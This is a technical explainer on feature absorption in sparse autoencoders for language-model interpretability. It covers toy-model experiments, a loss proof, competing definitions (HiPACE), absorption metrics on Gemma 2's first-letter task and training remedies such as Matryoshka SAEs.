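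Chanin and colleagues found such a pair in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. The ablation experiment described earlier showed that the model relies on this component to name the word's first letter.

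Absorption in this sense therefore requires both a gap and another latent that supplies the missing direction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which absorption occurs whenever the parent's latent doesn't fire on some part of a child concept. That would include a latent that misses "short" only because its threshold is too high, with no other latent making up for it. The SAE has then lost the information, whereas in absorption as defined here the reconstruction still contains it, but it comes from a latent with a misleading label.

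### A toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data, where the true features are known. They used four features, represented by orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 were each present in 5%. Each input was the sum of the vectors for the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these inputs.

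When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly with its own latent. Chanin and colleagues then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 was present, but kept it in 5% of the inputs. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 output the sum of both features' directions.

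*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post from the same project, lists some of the activations. When feature 0 was present alone, its latent fired at 0.99. When features 0 and 1 were both present, only feature 1's latent fired, at 1.42, which is about √2, the length of the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1.

Feature 0 occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with feature 1 in 5%.

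| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents: number active | Separate latents: L1 | Absorption: number active | Absorption: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, and the absorbing one has the lower loss under either penalty. The data contain no noise or superposition, and there are enough latents for all the features, so absorption doesn't require the usual difficulties of real activations.

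Independence protected the SAE in the first run because feature 1 sometimes occurred alone. A latent that wrote both directions would then have added feature 0 where it was absent, and the SAE had no spare latent to cancel the error. This protection disappears when there are more latents than features. In *Broken Latents*, a later post from the project, an SAE with eight latents learned four independent features. One latent represented features 0 and 1 together, and when it fired, the separate latents for those features did not. This is feature composition, as in the coloured shapes example. With a hierarchy, the same kind of gap can appear without any spare latents.

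### The proof that absorption lowers the loss

The toy model covers one set of frequencies, but Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss for any parent and child with perpendicular directions and fixed strengths. Let g (general) be the parent's direction and s (specific) the child's, both of length 1. The child never occurs without the parent. Let q_both be the probability that both features are present, and q_alone the probability that only the parent is.

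The proof compares a family of SAEs that differ in one number, δ, between 0 and 1:

general latent: encoder g − δs, decoder g

specific latent: encoder s, decoder s + δg

Each latent represents its own feature at δ = 0, and absorption is complete at δ = 1. The SAEs use ReLU and have no biases.

When an input has the parent alone, the activation is g. The general latent's value is (g − δs)·g = 1 and the specific latent's is s·g = 0, so the output is g, which is correct.

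When both features are present, the activation is g + s. The general latent's value is 1 − δ and the specific latent's is 1, so the output is (1 − δ)g + s + δg = g + s, which is again correct. Reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so δ affects the training loss only through the sparsity penalty.

The average L1 penalty is q_alone + (2 − δ)q_both, which falls by q_both for each unit of δ. If the child ever occurs, any increase in absorption therefore reduces the loss, and the lowest loss in the family is at δ = 1. The reduction is larger for children that occur more often.

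In the proof, the specific latent's decoder direction has length √(1 + δ²), but SAEs with an L1 penalty normally hold this length to 1. Part of the saving comes from the longer decoder. With the length held to 1, the specific latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²), so the penalty when both features are present is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This still falls steadily, from 2 without absorption (δ = 0) to about 1.41 with complete absorption (δ = 1). Complete absorption therefore saves about 0.59 per joint occurrence, instead of the 1 in the proof.

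No other dictionary can do better. If directions of length 1 have non-negative activations that add up to t, their weighted sum cannot be longer than t. For exact reconstruction, the activations must therefore add up to at least 1 for g and at least √2 for g + s. Complete absorption reaches both minimums.

An L0 penalty favours complete absorption but does not reward each step towards it, because both latents are active at every δ below 1 and L0 drops only when δ reaches 1. A JumpReLU latent switches off earlier, as soon as 1 − δ falls below its threshold.

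Chanin and colleagues also found absorption without a sparsity penalty, in a variant of TopK called BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Their test used 12 features. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all inputs. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 features on average, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit, and the SAE learned the absorbing pair. The test doesn't show what would happen with a limit well above 2.14.

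A solution's lower loss does not guarantee that training will reach it or stay there. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) partly explains why absorption persists. It proves that hierarchies give rise to absorption patterns that are partial minima of the training objective, meaning that no change to one group of variables lowers the loss while the others stay fixed. Training that reaches such a pattern may not easily leave it. In the paper's example, one latent responds only to Border Collies, while another responds to the other three dog breeds in the data.

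### When strengths vary

The proof assumes that both features always have the same strength. In a real model, a feature may be strong in one context and weak in another. The follow-up experiments therefore let the strength of the parent vary around 1, while the child's stayed at 1. Chanin and colleagues give these examples:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | General latent | Specific latent |
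|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In partial absorption, the general latent still fires when the child feature is present, but only weakly, and it switches off completely when the parent feature is weak enough.

The numbers match the family of SAEs in the proof with δ at about 0.78. The specific latent adds the child plus 0.78 of the parent, a vector of length √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27. The general latent adds the rest of the parent, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the general latent adds nothing, and the reconstruction contains slightly too much of the parent.

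Partial absorption occurs because the specific latent can only scale the two features up or down together. If it always wrote the full average amount of the parent, the reconstruction would contain too much of the parent on about half of the joint inputs, and the general latent cannot subtract the excess. If the specific latent writes somewhat less, the general latent can add the rest, which avoids most of that error. The general latent's activation is small, so it adds little to the L1 penalty.

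This makes absorption harder to measure. If the standard deviation of the parent's strength is 0.1, as the post states, the parent falls below 0.78 in only about 1% of joint occurrences. (Chanin and colleagues give 0.1 as the variance, which would make it about a quarter.) With a standard deviation of 0.1, a test that counts only cases where the latent doesn't activate at all would miss nearly all of the absorption. The latent would also appear to have almost perfect recall, even though its activation greatly understates the parent's strength.

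### When the hierarchy is imperfect

Most relations between concepts are less strict than the one between a word and its first letter. The sky, for example, is usually blue, but not always. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tests a looser relation by letting the child feature occur without its parent in 5% of the child's occurrences. The table gives the activations of the general latent, then the specific latent, for two strengths of the L1 penalty.

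| Input | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1.00, 0 | 0.98, 0 |
| Both | 0.61, 1.07 | 0, 1.40 |
| Child alone | 0, 0.93 | 0, 0.70 |

Absorption is slight with the weaker penalty, and both latents fire when they should. With the stronger penalty, the general latent never fires when the child feature is present, just as in a strict hierarchy.

The stronger penalty also makes the SAE reconstruct the child incorrectly when the parent is absent. The specific latent's activation of 1.40 when both features are present suggests that it writes them in equal parts. When it fires at 0.70 for the child alone, it therefore writes both the child and the absent parent at half the child's true strength. The lower penalty on the other 95% of the child's occurrences, where the parent is present, outweighs this error. So an absorbing latent can falsely indicate the parent, as well as hide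 it when it is present.

### Tied weights

Absorption requires a latent to have different encoder and decoder directions. With complete absorption in the toy model, the general latent has encoder direction g − s and decoder direction g, and the specific latent has encoder direction s and decoder direction g + s. For each latent, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.71.

The follow-up post therefore tried tied weights, which make each latent use the same direction for encoding and decoding, as in the SAEs that Cunningham and colleagues trained in 2023. A latent with direction g + s, scaled to length 1, would then fire at 0.71 when the parent occurs alone and add the absent child to the reconstruction, so absorption would increase the reconstruction error. The tied SAE recovered all four features in the toy model, despite the hierarchy. It also recovered ten features in nine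 dimensions, where their directions had to overlap, although its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

Readers of the post objected that tied weights make SAEs on real activations much less sparse. Bricken and colleagues had separated the encoder and decoder directions in 2023 because this helped the SAE distinguish similar features. Separate directions allow a latent to stay off when a similar feature causes interference, but they also allow a parent latent to stay off when a child feature is present. It is therefore hard to prevent absorption by restricting the encoder without also making similar features harder to distinguish.

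*Broken Latents* reports that the fix of tying encoder and decoder weights did not carry over from toy models to a language model. Tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B still had absorption or something like it. Further toy experiments suggest that the cause is the number of latents. Tied SAEs still recovered the features in a hierarchy when they had more latents than features, but not when they had fewer.

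The narrow test had 20 features but only five latents. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs learned exactly the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. In the next version, two of those five, features 5 and 7, occurred only with their parent, feature 12, a weaker feature with no latent of its own. The tied latents for features 5 and 7 then each included some of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other child. The negative part keeps the SAE from adding too much of feature 12 when both children are present. SAEs for language models are probably in a similar position, because the models are likely to represent more features than any SAE has latents.

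Even a single latent does not isolate the parent. Another experiment in *Broken Latents* trained one latent on data with a parent feature, two child features and an unrelated feature. The parent occurred in 30% of inputs, and each child in 40% of those. Inputs containing the parent therefore average to the parent's direction plus 0.4 times each child's, and the latent learned a mixture of this kind. Its encoder and decoder directions were nearly identical, so this is not absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, in which the general latent turns away from the child. Merging related concepts into one direction is closer to a different phenomenon that another group also calls absorption.

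### HiPACE and a different meaning of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean that child latents collapse into a shared parent direction. For example, a single latent for fruit might replace separate latents for apple, banana and pear. This is the reverse of the "short" example, where the child's latent survives and takes over the parent's direction. The preprint derives a formula for when the collapse becomes worthwhile.

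In its model of the data, every child direction is the parent's direction plus something of its own:

u_i = g + αr_i

The directions g and r_i are orthonormal, and α sets how distinctive the children are. If k children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, or kg plus α times the sum of their r_i. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent.

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to encode this activation. With a latent for each child, the SAE needs k active latents and makes no error, so the cost is λk. With only a parent latent, it needs one active latent, which writes kg and leaves out everything specific to the children. The error is α²k, so the cost is λ + α²k. The parent latent is at least as cheap when

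λ + α²k ≤ λk

or, for k greater than 1,

λ ≥ λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

For example, suppose three fruits are present at once and α = 0.5. The threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with three child latents and 1.05 with the parent latent, so the children remain separate. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the parent latent is favoured. The threshold is 0.5 for two children and falls towards 0.25 as more occur together.

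At k = 1, the denominator is zero and there is no threshold. Using one child latent gives a loss of λ, while using the parent latent gives λ + α², which is higher for every value of λ. The parent latent cannot reduce the number of activations, because the child latent already needs only one. The token "short" is an example of k = 1, because it is a single word with a single first letter. The formula therefore does not predict when the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found will occur. The option with the lower loss at k = 1 is a child latent whose decoder direction contains the parent's, much like latent 1085. HiPACE treats this option as the alternative to absorption, but Chanin and colleagues include it in what they call absorption.

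The comparison also leaves out other dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues consider one mixture, a parent latent with additional latents for some of the r_i, and show that it never beats both of the simple options at once. They do not consider compound latents, such as one for "apple and banana", which would reconstruct that pair exactly with one activation and have a lower loss than either option. Sixteen children would need 120 such latents to cover every pair, so the formula fits best when the SAE is too narrow for compounds or when no combination is common.

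Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns a different notion of absorption from the one in *A is for Absorption*. They distinguish whether the dictionary contains a parent latent, whether a child latent fires on a given input, and whether a latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. The theorem addresses only the first. Results about one notion can't confirm or refute claims about another.

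### How well HiPACE's prediction holds up

HiPACE's main synthetic test covered 30 combinations of family size and α. For each one, Zhang and colleagues found the λ at which the parent latent gave a lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two children. The formula's prediction was always within 5.3% of this value. However, the test did not involve training an SAE. It calculated the same two losses that appear in the proof, so it mainly confirms that the most common value of k is a good stand-in for a mixture of values.

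In a more demanding test, trained TopK SAEs switched from child latents to a parent latent within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what was specific to individual children.

Zhang and colleagues then tested on a language model whether noun families with a lower predicted threshold have more absorption. They preregistered the test, fixing the measure and the criterion for success before the main analysis. They took 50 families from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and ran the words through Pythia-160M and a public TopK SAE with 32,768 latents. They measured absorption as the share of words in a family that had the same most active latent. Success required a correlation of −0.6 or below between predicted threshold and absorption, but the result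 was +0.41, in the wrong direction. A repeat on the larger Pythia-410M gave +0.49.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to family size. A small family can have a high share by chance, since one word out of four is 25%. When they corrected for this, the correlations fell to nearly zero and so no longer count against the theory, but they don't support it either. Another problem is that the test presented the words one at a time, so k was 1, but the formula used the family size in place of k.

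They then developed a new measure on the same 50 families. It compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the directions of the individual children. This gap had the expected negative correlation with the predicted threshold, after controlling for family size. Zhang and colleagues fixed the procedure and applied it to families that they had not used before:

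| Layer | Shared direction | Original families | New families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Average of the family | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11 | Main axis of variation within the family | −0.933 | −0.914 |

The correlations on new families were also stronger than those in 500 trials that used children from other families. The pattern is therefore unlikely to result from chance or from choosing a measure that happened to fit the first 50 families.

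It is weaker evidence for the formula itself. With family size held constant, the predicted threshold depends almost entirely on α, which measures how much the children's activations differ from one another. A family with very similar activations may be easier for one decoder direction to match, whatever the balance between error and sparsity. The measure also differs between the two layers, and the layer 6 version failed the comparison with shuffled families at layer 11. Zhang and colleagues added the parent's direction or a child's direction to the activations at layer 6, and either one changed the model's preference for the parent category by 0.0523. This shows that the model uses something the family shares, but it does not distinguish a parent feature from its children.

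### SAEs that learn no clean features

Both accounts of absorption assume that an SAE's latents line up with features, or with simple sums of them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a setting where they mostly do not. The experiment followed a plan from a research agenda by Lionel Levine on when SAEs recover nested features and when they merge them. In the agenda's theory, the best dictionary for a single nested pair has one direction for the parent and one for the parent and child together, which is the same absorbing pair as in the toy model.

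Plascencia's data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. An ordinary feature occurred in one input out of 32. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, the child could occur only with its parent, so it occurred in one input out of 1,024. The SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty. An SAE counted as a success if each feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if its direction was very close to a combination of two features.

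None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent. They also activated far too many latents at once. In one setting, the average input contained eight features but activated about 123 of the 256 latents. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

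In the setting with the highest typical similarity, doubling the length of training raised it only from 0.727 to 0.729. A standard small-batch optimizer gave a similar result. Another 3,300 SAEs across the whole range of settings also produced no recoveries or merges, though a third of them had only 128 latents, which made full recovery impossible. Changing the share of nested pairs made little difference. Doubling the width to 512 helped more, but still only 3.6% of the features had a latent that met the standard.

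This does not contradict the proof, which shows that absorption lowers the loss for a parent and child whose features the SAE otherwise represents cleanly. The conditions were also much less favourable to absorption than in the original toy model. Eight features were present at once in 64 dimensions, compared with an average of 0.4 in 50 dimensions. Each nested pair occurred together about 50 times less often, so absorption would lower the loss by proportionally less. Plascencia also notes that making more pairs nested changed both how often the children occurred and how much they depended on their parents, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

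The design of the SAE may matter as much as the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an equal number of latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the same setting and on the same data, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Packing so many features into so few dimensions therefore did not make poor recovery unavoidable in this experiment.

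## How often absorption occurs in language models

In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the true features and can see every gap in a latent's firing. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so counting gaps requires a concept with an undisputed label for every token. Sentiment and topic are poor choices because people disagree about borderline cases, and an apparent gap may be a labeling error. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which a short program can read off for every token in the vocabulary. Spelling also provides many hierarchies, since a feature for a particular word is always a child of the feature for its first letter.

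### The spelling task

A language model receives each token as a single unit rather than as a sequence of letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B accurately named the first letter of both short and long tokens, but it became worse at spelling out whole tokens as they got longer.

Each prompt contains lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with an incomplete line such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the token "dog" rather than at the end of the line, where the model gives its answer. They used only tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of these tokens and tested the probes and the SAEs on the other 20%.

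Most of the results come from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, which all use JumpReLU. To check other types, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two smaller open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption occurred in these SAEs too.

To find out which latents matter for the answer, they measured how much ablating each one reduces

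m = (logit of the correct letter) − (average logit of the other 25 letters).

A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token. Suppose S has a score of 20 and the other letters average 12, so m is 8. If ablating a latent lowers the score for S to 14 and doesn't change the others, m falls to 2, so the latent's ablation effect is 6. A latent that raises the scores of all the letters equally has no effect on m. Chanin and colleagues also tried subtracting the highest wrong score instead of the average, which gave slightly higher absorption rates but the same overall pattern.

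### Single latents compared with linear probes

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the letter's probe. One or two latents usually stood out from the rest. A k-sparse probe with k = 1 gave nearly the same results.

None of the SAEs matched the linear probes, though some shortfall is unsurprising because the probes had the advantage of labels. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, which fire almost only on the right letter but miss many of its tokens, while SAEs with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that at an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens of 8.9 different letters, on average.

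No single intermediate L0 suits every letter. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 30 to 50 for some letters, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. This may be partly because false positives lower precision more for rare letters. For example, a latent that fires on 90% of the tokens that start with a given letter and 1% of all other tokens has a precision of 0.91 if one token in ten starts with that letter, but only 0.31 if one in 200 does.

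### The missing word "short"

Absorption accounts for at least some of the low recall. For example, latent 6510, the main latent for S, fired on every S word in one prompt except "short". The probe still detected the S in "short", and the model could name the letter, so the activation contained this information. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", supplied it.

A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe. Latent 6510's similarity is about 0.6, so it contributes about 0.6 when its activation is 1. Latent 1085's similarity is only 0.12, but its activation is about five times as large, so it also contributes about 0.6.

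Ablating latent 1085 reduced m far more than ablating any other latent on that token. The effect came from the latent's component along the probe direction, which accounts for only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the squared length of the latent's output. Removing the rest of the output made no noticeable difference.

Absorption may also explain some of the failures in another experiment, in which Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by setting the main latent for the correct letter to zero and raising the main latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit often changed the answer to the new letter, and narrower SAEs worked better than wider ones. These are average results, though. The edit worked completely on some tokens and did nothing on others. Absorption would produce such failures, because setting a latent to zero changes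 nothing if it is already zero. Chanin and colleagues did not test whether absorption had occurred on the tokens where the edit failed.

### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues then counted cases like "short" automatically. Each letter's main latents were the best single latent and any others that their k-sparse test identified as splits. They collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. For each of these tokens, they estimated every latent's ablation effect with integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids rerunning the model once per latent.

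A token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect passes two tests. Its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 greater than that of the next latent. The rate is

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens that start with S. The main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass both tests for absorption. The absorption rate is then 6%, even though the main latents miss 15% of the tokens. The other 90 tokens may be simple misses, or they may be cases of absorption that the tests don't detect.

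Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They say that any gap between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked about as well as 1.0, because a typical absorbing latent has an effect above 6 and all the others are well below 0.5. The similarity threshold of 0.025 is much less demanding, since about one random direction in nine would exceed it by chance in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream. Chanin and colleagues use this threshold mainly to save computation, so the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation effect.

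The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with a lower L0 and in wider SAEs. The effect of L0 is expected from the proof about the training loss. Width probably matters because a wider SAE has room for more latents for individual words, and each of these can absorb the word's first letter. An SAE with 16,000 latents can have separate latents for only a small share of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary. The rates varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

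The absorption rate weights every token in the test set equally, however often it occurs in ordinary text. Common words are the most likely to have their own latents, and according to the proof, absorption has a larger benefit for child features that occur more often. Absorption may therefore affect a larger share of the words in ordinary text than of the vocabulary.

### Where the metric stops working

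Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate only in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Ablating a latent at the word "dog" affects the answer only while the model still uses the information stored there. At around layer 18, attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, copies the word's first letter to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Chanin and colleagues located this step with activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen positions to see which ones affect the answer. After that, ablating latents at the word has little effect, so the measured absorption rate would fall towards zero even if the general latents still had the same gaps, as Chanin and colleagues expect they do.

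The metric probably undercounts absorption in the earlier layers too. It requires one latent to have a much larger effect than all the others, so it misses cases where several latents share the letter's direction. It also requires the main latents to be completely inactive, which excludes the partial absorption seen in toy models when the strength of the parent feature varied.

### SAEBench's measure

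The version in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench addresses these limits by replacing ablation with a calculation of what each latent writes along the probe direction. It uses three quantities for each token:

- P is the amount of the probe direction in the model's activation.
- M is the total amount that the letter's main latents write.
- A is the total amount that other latents write, counting only positive contributions.

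If M is at least as large as P, the main latents account for the whole letter, and the token's absorption score is zero. Otherwise the score is

A / (A + M).

The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this score, so that higher values are better.

When P is 10, the score is 1 if no main latent fires and one other latent contributes all 10. The score is 0.4 if the main latents contribute 6 and three others contribute a total of 4. The original metric would count no absorption in the second example, because a main latent fired. Karvonen and colleagues adopted the new measure after inspecting individual cases by hand. In some SAEs, most of the absorption they saw was partial, shared between several latents, or both.

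The new measure works at every layer, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the output of the absorbing latents. By default, it has no minimum similarity or contribution and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so an unrelated latent that happens to overlap slightly with the probe direction can raise the score. These small overlaps do not cancel out because the sum leaves out negative contributions. The new measure may therefore overestimate absorption, which the original metric probably underestimates.

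Both measures show the same main trends. Karvonen and colleagues applied theirs to Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16,000 to a million, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including layer 19 of the 2B model, where the ablation metric cannot be used. Absorption increased with width in both models. It also increased between 4,000 and 65,000 latents in their own SAEs, though the size of the increase varied greatly with the training method. Absorption was lower at higher L0. They trained each of their own SAEs on 500 million tokens, so the wider ones may have been further from fully trained.

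The results for the much smaller Pythia-160M followed a different pattern. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because small models have weaker representations of concepts such as spelling. If a model barely represents a letter, an SAE's failure to find it is only weak evidence of a flaw in the SAE. Other researchers use various cut-offs to deal with this problem. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes only letters for which the linear probe has an F1 above 0.6. Cao and colleagues apply their cut-off to the SAE instead, and count a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

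*A Geometric View* treats two-letter beginnings such as "st" as children of the first letter, and in one setting it finds absorption on 35% of a letter's tokens. It also measures absorption without a probe, using only the labels and the latents' activations. Its looser definition doesn't require another latent to supply the missing direction, so this kind of measure can include tokens where the expected latent simply fails to activate. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they all use first letters.

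### Compressed models

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which sets many of its weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, studied whether SAEs trained on the original model still work on the compressed model. They pruned half of the weights in the attention and MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B using WANDA, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input and removes the lowest-scoring ones.

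They then tested four SAEs on the pruned model: the original Gemma Scope SAE, two copies of it with 25% and 50% of their weights removed, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model's activations. The table gives SAEBench's absorption score for the residual stream (higher means more absorption), the score for full absorption, in which other latents take over the letter completely, and the average number of main latents per letter.

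| SAE | Absorption score | Full absorption | Main latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.106 | 0.102 | 1.15 |
| Original, 25% pruned | 0.106 | 0.096 | 1.27 |
| Original, 50% pruned | 0.111 | 0.098 | 1.15 |
| Trained on the pruned model | 0.355 | 0.001 | 2.38 |

With the original SAE, other latents fully replaced the first-letter latents on about a tenth of the tokens. The standard deviation across letters was also about a tenth (0.102), so some letters had rates well above the average.

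A fully absorbed token has a score of 1, so full absorption accounts for nearly all of the original SAE's score of 0.106. Partial absorption seems to be rare in this SAE, which fits its use of JumpReLU, an activation function that switches a weakly active latent off instead of letting it fire weakly. So for this SAE, it probably matters little that the original metric counts only cases where the main latents are inactive.

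The SAE trained on the pruned model shows almost the reverse. Its main latents nearly always fired when they should have, but other latents supplied about a third of the letter's direction on average. It has over three times as much absorption as the original SAE by one measure and about a hundredth as much by the other. It may be better for a researcher who only needs to know whether a word starts with S, because its main latents fire, but worse for one who wants to remove the letter by ablating those latents, because much of the letter's direction would remain.

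Gupte and colleagues describe the absorption scores of the four SAEs as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. In a figure caption, they also describe higher scores as better, although their appendix defines a higher score as more absorption. For the output of the MLP layer, the original and new SAEs had closer absorption scores (0.345 and 0.409), but their full absorption scores again differed greatly (0.041 and 0.001).

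Removing half of the original SAE's weights hardly changed its absorption in the residual stream. All four SAEs ran on the pruned language model, so the comparison can't show whether pruning the language model causes absorption. Finding out would require testing the original SAE on the original model in the same way.

### Whether spelling is representative

The reason for absorption can also apply to concepts other than letters, when a specific concept always implies a general one. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of India and Asia, pig and mammal, and red and colour. The proof that absorption lowers the loss applies to these pairs too, provided the model represents both concepts as directions on the same token. The reduction in loss depends on how often the specific concept occurs, and "pig" is no rarer than many of the words whose first letters are absorbed.

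However, spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" starts with S in every context. Hierarchies based on meaning can be looser. For example, "apple" is sometimes a fruit and sometimes a company. There is less reason to expect absorption in these cases, but a strong enough sparsity penalty still produced it in the toy model with an imperfect hierarchy.

First letters are also common enough that many SAEs learn a latent for each one. An SAE may have no latent for a rarer general concept, or only several narrower latents. The general concept is then still hard to study, but because of incompleteness in the first case and splitting in the second, not absorption.

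Most existing work on semantic concepts doesn't test whether a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept. The Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues decomposed looks like an absorbing latent, but they didn't check whether a general latent for scientists fails to activate on mentions of Einstein. The HiPACE experiments with 50 families of nouns instead tested whether latents for specific concepts merge into a general one.

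*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the measurement beyond spelling, applying the same scores to families of related concepts in GPT-2 as well as to first letters. Semantic labels are less certain than first letters because they depend on context. A latent for mammals shouldn't fire on "bat" in a baseball report, so a list of mammal names isn't enough to measure its recall. The first-letter results are strong evidence that absorption happens in real SAEs, but they give little indication of how often a latent for mammals or scientists has similar gaps.

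## Training methods that try to keep general and specific features apart

An absorbing pair of latents does well in training because it reconstructs activations as accurately as a clean pair while using one fewer latent. A remedy has to change how the two pairs compare in training. Matryoshka SAEs raise the absorbing pair's reconstruction error, tree-structured SAEs remove its one-latent advantage, and C²R penalizes latents whose directions overlap. Matching pursuit changes how the SAE selects latents, but training still seems to reward absorption.

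### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each made up of the first m latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced the design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the main part of the loss is

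‖a − â_m1‖² + ‖a − â_m2‖² + … + ‖a − â_M‖²

for a series of widths that ends with the full dictionary, M. One typical SAE of this kind has 65,536 latents and inner dictionaries of 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the larger ones. Let g and s be perpendicular unit vectors for the letter and the word, so that the activation on "short" is g + s. The smallest dictionary's squared error on "short" is 1 if the general latent fires and reconstructs g, and 2 if absorption keeps it from firing. Absorption still saves one active latent, which reduces an L0 penalty by λ, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction loss each time the word occurs, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1.

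The protection against absorption depends on where the general and specific latents fall in the nested dictionaries. If both are in the smallest dictionary, every nested reconstruction includes both, and absorption still lowers the training loss as it did before.

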